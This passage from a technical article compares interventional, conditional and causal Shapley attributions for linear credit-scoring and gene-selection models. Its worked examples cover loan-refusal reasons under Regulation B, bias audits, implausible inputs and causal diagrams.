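5. **Interventional credit is zero where β = 0.** If it isn't, the program may have computed conditional attributions or matched the coefficients to the wrong columns. The feature may also enter the model by another route. For example, a bank's model might give income a coefficient of zero but also use the ratio of debt to income, in which case changing income does change the score.

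## Choosing which attribution to report

Once a program passes these tests, the analyst still has to decide which attribution to report. Recent papers disagree about which one is standard. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) describes the interventional version as dominant in recent work and in the most common software. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard. Gnasso works with the conditional version but argues that the two estimate different quantities, so neither is better for every purpose. Chen and colleagues took a similar view in 2020. The table applies this view to some common questions.

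| Question | Suitable quantity |
|---|---|
| How much would the model's output change after resetting one input to its mean? | Interventional attribution |
| Which scored factors led to a refusal? | Interventional attribution, measured from a stated comparison group |
| How does learning a feature's value move the expected prediction? | Conditional attribution |
| Which variables carry information about an outcome? | Conditional attributions, or interventional ones for a model that spreads its weights |
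| Do scores differ with a sensitive feature? | The association between that feature and the score |
| What would happen to the score if the feature changed in the world? | A causal effect, which requires a causal diagram |

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends reporting the assumptions behind an attribution along with the numbers, and offers a ten-item checklist. A report of conditional attributions should include the list of features and the method used to estimate Σ, since both affect the result.

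### Changing the model's output

Chen and colleagues tested the first use on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They trained a logistic regression to predict whether a borrower would default, and computed both kinds of attribution for each applicant. For each kind, they ranked the applicant's features by attribution and set them to their means one at a time, up to ten features. The predicted log odds of default fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking.

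For a linear model, each interventional attribution equals the reduction in output from resetting that feature. Resetting features in order of interventional attribution, largest first, therefore reduces the output at least as much at every step as any other ranking would.

For example, suppose the log odds of default are 2x1 + x2, where x1 measures missed payments and x2 measures credit card debt, both standardised, with a correlation of 0.6. An applicant with x = (1, 1.5) has interventional attributions of 2 and 1.5, and conditional attributions of 1.4 and 2.1. The conditional attributions rank debt first, but resetting debt to its mean of 0 lowers the log odds by 1.5, while resetting missed payments lowers them by 2. Resetting both lowers the log odds by 3.5, whichever is reset first.

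The guarantee holds only for signed attributions. Chen and colleagues explain their result by saying that the interventional method starts with the feature whose attribution has the largest absolute value. But a feature with a large negative attribution is already lowering the applicant's risk, so resetting it would raise the log odds.

The experiment shows how the model responds to edited inputs, but it did not test whether applicants could make those changes. The features included age, which applicants cannot change, and closing a bank account might change several other features at once. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the changes would get anyone approved or make anyone more likely to repay.

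### Reasons for refusing a loan

Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give refused applicants the specific reasons or tell them that they have a right to ask for them. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the lender uses a credit scoring system, the reasons must relate only to factors that the system scores, and the lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. A postcode that the model doesn't use therefore cannot be given as a reason, even if its conditional attribution is large.

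The CFPB withdrew two circulars on refusal notices, one of them about complex algorithms, on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. It amended Regulation B in April 2026, but the changes described in its *12 CFR Part 1002* concern discrimination, discouraging applicants and special lending programmes, not the reasons for a refusal.

The official interpretation accepts several methods of selecting reasons, including finding the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average for all applicants. In a linear scorecard, factor i contributes βixi points, so its shortfall is −βi(xi − μi), the interventional attribution with its sign reversed. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) calls the task straightforward for additive models, but says that interactions between features complicate it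 even in an otherwise linear model.

Conditional attributions can also misrepresent factors that the bank does score. Suppose the second bank, with β = (2, 1) and ρ = 0.6, also deducts points for missed payments, which are independent of income and postcode. An applicant with an income of 0.4 and a postcode index of 2 has missed many payments, so the bank refuses the loan. The conditional attribution of income is −0.28, as calculated earlier. A notice based on it could list income as a reason for the refusal, even though this applicant's income earned more points than average.

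Another accepted method compares the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark, so μi becomes the average among those people. This can change the order of the reasons. Suppose the second bank uses only income and postcode and requires a score of 2. The score has a variance of 7.4, and its covariance is 2.6 with income and 2.2 with the postcode index. Among applicants who score exactly 2, the average income is therefore 2 × 2.6/7.4 = 0.70 and the average postcode index is 2 × 2.2/7.4 = 0.59. The table shows the attributions for a refused applicant with x = (−0.2, −0.8).

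| Comparison group | Income | Postcode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | −0.4 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Applicants who score 2 | −1.8 | −1.4 | −3.2 |

Postcode is the leading reason in the first row and income in the second, and the official interpretation accepts both methods.

*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) reports a similar reversal in simulated data. One applicant had recently fallen seriously behind on a debt and was using 53 percent of their revolving credit. The late debt contributed most to the low score when the applicant was compared with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, but revolving credit use contributed most when the comparison was with narrowly passing applicants who had more similar payment histories.

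Sudjianto and Burakov also distinguish the reasons for a refusal from information about default. They measure the latter by how much a characteristic changes the odds of default once the rest of the record is known. A characteristic that raises the probability of default from 10 to 20 percent, for example, multiplies the odds by 2.25. If a record lists the same late payment twice, neither entry adds anything by this measure, because the other already provides the same information. A scorecard could still deduct points for both entries, and those deductions would help explain a refusal.

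Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, agree that the law requires reasons to reflect the model's decision accurately, but argue that this requirement alone doesn't determine how to evaluate the reasons. They examined a US bank's proposed procedure for selecting reasons and concluded that the legal setting justifies some of the procedure's choices and leaves others open. A linear model leaves fewer choices, but the lender must still pick a comparison group.

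### Finding informative variables

In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues used a model only to find genes that influence drug response. They took real measurements of gene activity from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, but simulated the drug response so that they would know which genes influenced it. They chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random and set the response to the sum of those genes' activity levels plus Gaussian noise. They then fitted a Lasso model and ranked the genes by mean absolute attribution.

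A random ranking would place 4 of the 40 causal genes among the first 100 on average. Both attributions did better, and the conditional ranking recovered more causal genes than the interventional one.

A likely reason is that the Lasso sometimes picks the wrong gene from a correlated group. Suppose a causal gene A and a non-causal gene B have a correlation of 0.9, and the Lasso uses only B. A's interventional attribution is then zero, but its mean absolute conditional attribution is 72 percent of B's, which may be enough to rank it above many unrelated genes. If the Lasso correctly uses only A, however, B's mean absolute conditional attribution is 72 percent of A's. Conditional attributions can therefore help identify a group of genes worth testing in the laboratory, but not which member of the group is causal.

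Chen and colleagues then replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, which spreads weight among correlated genes. The Elastic Net's interventional attributions recovered more causal genes than the Lasso's interventional attributions, and about as many as the Lasso's conditional attributions. Tuning and fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while computing the conditional attributions took six hours. The Cholesky method would narrow this difference, but the Elastic Net would still not require estimating the 500,500 distinct entries of a covariance matrix for 1,000 genes.

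The simulation was favourable in several ways. Every causal gene had the same weight, the effects were additive, and the causal genes were chosen at random, whereas real causal genes often work together in pathways. Chen and colleagues also didn't compare their rankings with the simplest alternative, ranking each gene by its own correlation with the response.

A more serious limitation is that they calculated the response from the genes, so the response could not affect any gene's activity. In real patients, disease also changes gene activity. Conditional attributions can then credit irrelevant variables, as in the earlier example of breakfast and the diabetes test. Martin and Haufe conclude that such measures are unsuitable for scientific discovery without causal knowledge.

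Rankings of correlated features can also be unstable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that when such features have equal effects, switching to conditional attributions doesn't help. In the earlier example with ρ = 0.99, a new sample barely changes the Shapley effects but can reverse the ranking. Reporting the two features as tied would avoid the problem.

### Detecting bias

If a bank excludes a sensitive feature from its model, that feature's interventional attribution is zero. This confirms that the model doesn't use the feature directly, but scores may still vary with the feature because other inputs are correlated with it. Chen and colleagues suggest using conditional attributions to detect this, and note that correlation analysis can detect it too.

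With only two features, the conditional attribution of an unused feature gives the same information as the slope from regressing the scores on that feature, because the attribution is half that slope times the feature's value. If the analyst lists more features, the attribution can change, but the slope stays the same.

A sensitive feature can also have a nonzero conditional attribution when the score is independent of it. Suppose f(x) = x1 − x2, where x1 and x2 are independent and each has a correlation of 0.5 with a sensitive feature x3. The two associations cancel, so the score is independent of x3. But x3 helps to predict x2 when only x1 is known, and helps to predict x1 when only x2 is known. Averaging over all orderings gives x3 an attribution of (x1 − x2)/18, which is nonzero for almost everyone. An auditor who wants to know whether scores differ with a sensitive feature should therefore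 measure the association between them directly.

The auditor can also work out which inputs produce it. For a linear model and a sensitive feature Z that the model doesn't use,

Cov(f, Z) = ∑ βi Cov(Xi, Z)

Each term is the covariance between Z and one feature's interventional attribution. In the example, x1 contributes 0.5 and x2 contributes −0.5.

*Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (2018) defines a proxy as a part of the model that both influences the output and is statistically associated with the protected attribute. x1 is a proxy by this definition, even though the full score is independent of x3. Neither kind of attribution can determine whether the model is unfair, because that depends on the standard of fairness.

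In April 2026, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule that removed the "effects test" from Regulation B and stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability, which is liability for a neutral policy with unequal effects. *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell, gives July 21, 2026 as the effective date. Under the CFPB's reading of the act, a correlation between scores and a protected attribute is not enough to make a lender liable.

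### Inputs that never occur

A common objection to interventional attributions is that they combine one person's known values with unrelated values of the other features, which can produce inputs that never occur in practice. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* points out that the training data contains no such inputs, so the model's output on them may be meaningless. Someone could also change the model's output on these inputs to hide its use of a sensitive feature.

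This is a serious problem for nonlinear models. Suppose two standardised features have a correlation of 0.99. One model is f(x) = x1, and a second model is f(x) = x1 + 10 × max(0, x2 − x1 − 1). The added term is zero unless x2 exceeds x1 by more than 1. A difference that large is seven standard deviations from the mean, so the two models make the same predictions for practically every real case. The table shows the attributions for a person with x = (1, 1).

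| Model | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| x1 only | 1, 0 | 0.505, 0.495 |
| With the extra term | −0.95, 1.95 | 0.505, 0.495 |

The interventional attributions change completely because drawing the features independently often makes x2 exceed x1 by more than 1.

Two linear models that agree on all real cases must have the same coefficients, provided that no feature is an exact linear combination of the others, so they also agree on impossible inputs. For a linear model, only the means of the unknown features matter, so the interventional value function needs just one artificial input for each coalition. That input may be implausible, but the model computes its output using the same coefficients as for real cases.

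The objection still has some force if the final output isn't linear, for example because the bank caps the score or reports a probability. Even for a linear score, the attribution may describe a change that no applicant could make, such as reducing their income to the average without affecting anything else.

As a compromise, *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* proposes drawing the unknown features from their overall distribution and discarding implausible combinations. For a linear model, this can again give credit to features the model does not use. Suppose f(x) = x1 and the method keeps only combinations in which x1 and x2 differ by less than 1. If only x2 = 2 is known, the average of the remaining x1 values is 1.51 instead of 0. The unused x2 therefore receives half of this, about 0.76.

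### Causal effects in the world

Neither attribution shows what would happen if an applicant's circumstances changed. For the second bank's applicant, with β = (2, 1), x = (1, 2) and ρ = 0.6, the interventional attributions are (2, 2) and the conditional ones are (1.1, 2.9). These values are the same whatever causes the correlation, but the effect of a higher income on the score depends on the cause, because a rise in income might also lead the applicant to move to a more expensive area.

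*Causal Shapley Values* takes this into account by defining v(S) as the expected score after someone intervenes in the world to set the features in S. Suppose income influences postcode. Setting income to 1 raises the expected postcode index to 0.6, so v(1) = 2.6. Setting the postcode index to 2 leaves the expected income at 0, so v(2) = 2. Income therefore adds 2.6 if it comes first and 4 − 2 = 2 if it comes second, for an average of 2.3. Postcode receives the other 1.7.

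van de Wiel and colleagues instead use asymmetric attributions, which keep the conditional value function but average only over orderings in which causes precede their effects. With income first, the attributions are (2.6, 1.4). The table compares all four methods under different explanations of the same correlation.

| Source of the correlation | Interventional | Conditional | Causal | Asymmetric |
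|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income influences postcode | 2, 2 | 1.1, 2.9 | 2.3, 1.7 | 2.6, 1.4 |
| Postcode influences income | 2, 2 | 1.1, 2.9 | 0.8, 3.2 | −0.4, 4.4 |
| A hidden common cause | 2, 2 | 1.1, 2.9 | 2, 2 | 1.1, 2.9 |
| Each influences the other | 2, 2 | 1.1, 2.9 | 1.1, 2.9 | 1.1, 2.9 |

Every row has the same means and covariance matrix, so choosing the right row requires outside knowledge, such as the order of events or the results of an experiment.

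Even in the first row, the last two methods measure different things. Raising income from 0 to 1 would increase the expected score by 2 directly and by 0.6 through the postcode. The asymmetric attribution of 2.6 equals this total effect, which is why van de Wiel and colleagues find that it matches standard mediation analysis when there are two variables. The causal attribution of 2.3 is halfway between the direct effect and the total effect. Both describe effects on the bank's score, so finding the effect of income on whether the applicant repays requires a causal model that includes repayment.

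*Causal Shapley Values* says that the choice between the two may depend on the context, since people often give most of the credit to the first cause in a chain of events. It also identifies a weakness of asymmetric attributions: they can change when a causal arrow of zero strength is added to the diagram. In a linear model, the added arrow makes no difference if the features are independent, because each feature contributes the same amount in every ordering. It does make a difference if the features are correlated for a reason other than that arrow. In the third row, adding a zero-strength arrow from income to postcode would change the asymmetric attributions from (1.1, 2.9) to (2.6, 1.4).

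Restricting the orderings can also change a study's conclusions. Van de Wiel and colleagues assume that genes influence disease state, which leaves three of the six orderings of genes, disease state and a confounder such as age. In one of their simulations, genes were twice as important as disease state under the asymmetric method but only half as important under the symmetric one. They consider such restrictions incompatible with interventional attributions. In a linear model, the restriction would not change those attributions, because a feature's interventional contribution is the same in every ordering.

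A causal diagram may not be enough to assign responsibility for a particular decision. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that rejects all women and checks the credit scores of men only. It rejects Alice, who has bad credit. SHAP and similar tools tend to split responsibility about equally between her gender and her credit, although the bank never checked her credit. The paper reports that causal Shapley values also conflict with the causal structure in some cases, and proposes a measure that accounts for which causal paths were active for the individual.

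Alice's case requires an interaction, because gender determines whether credit matters. A linear model has no such interaction, since each feature's coefficient is the same for everyone. But lenders often combine a linear score with rules that automatically reject some applicants, and attributions of the score do not explain those rejections. When such a rule rejects an applicant, the CFPB requires the lender to disclose the specific factor that triggered the rejection.
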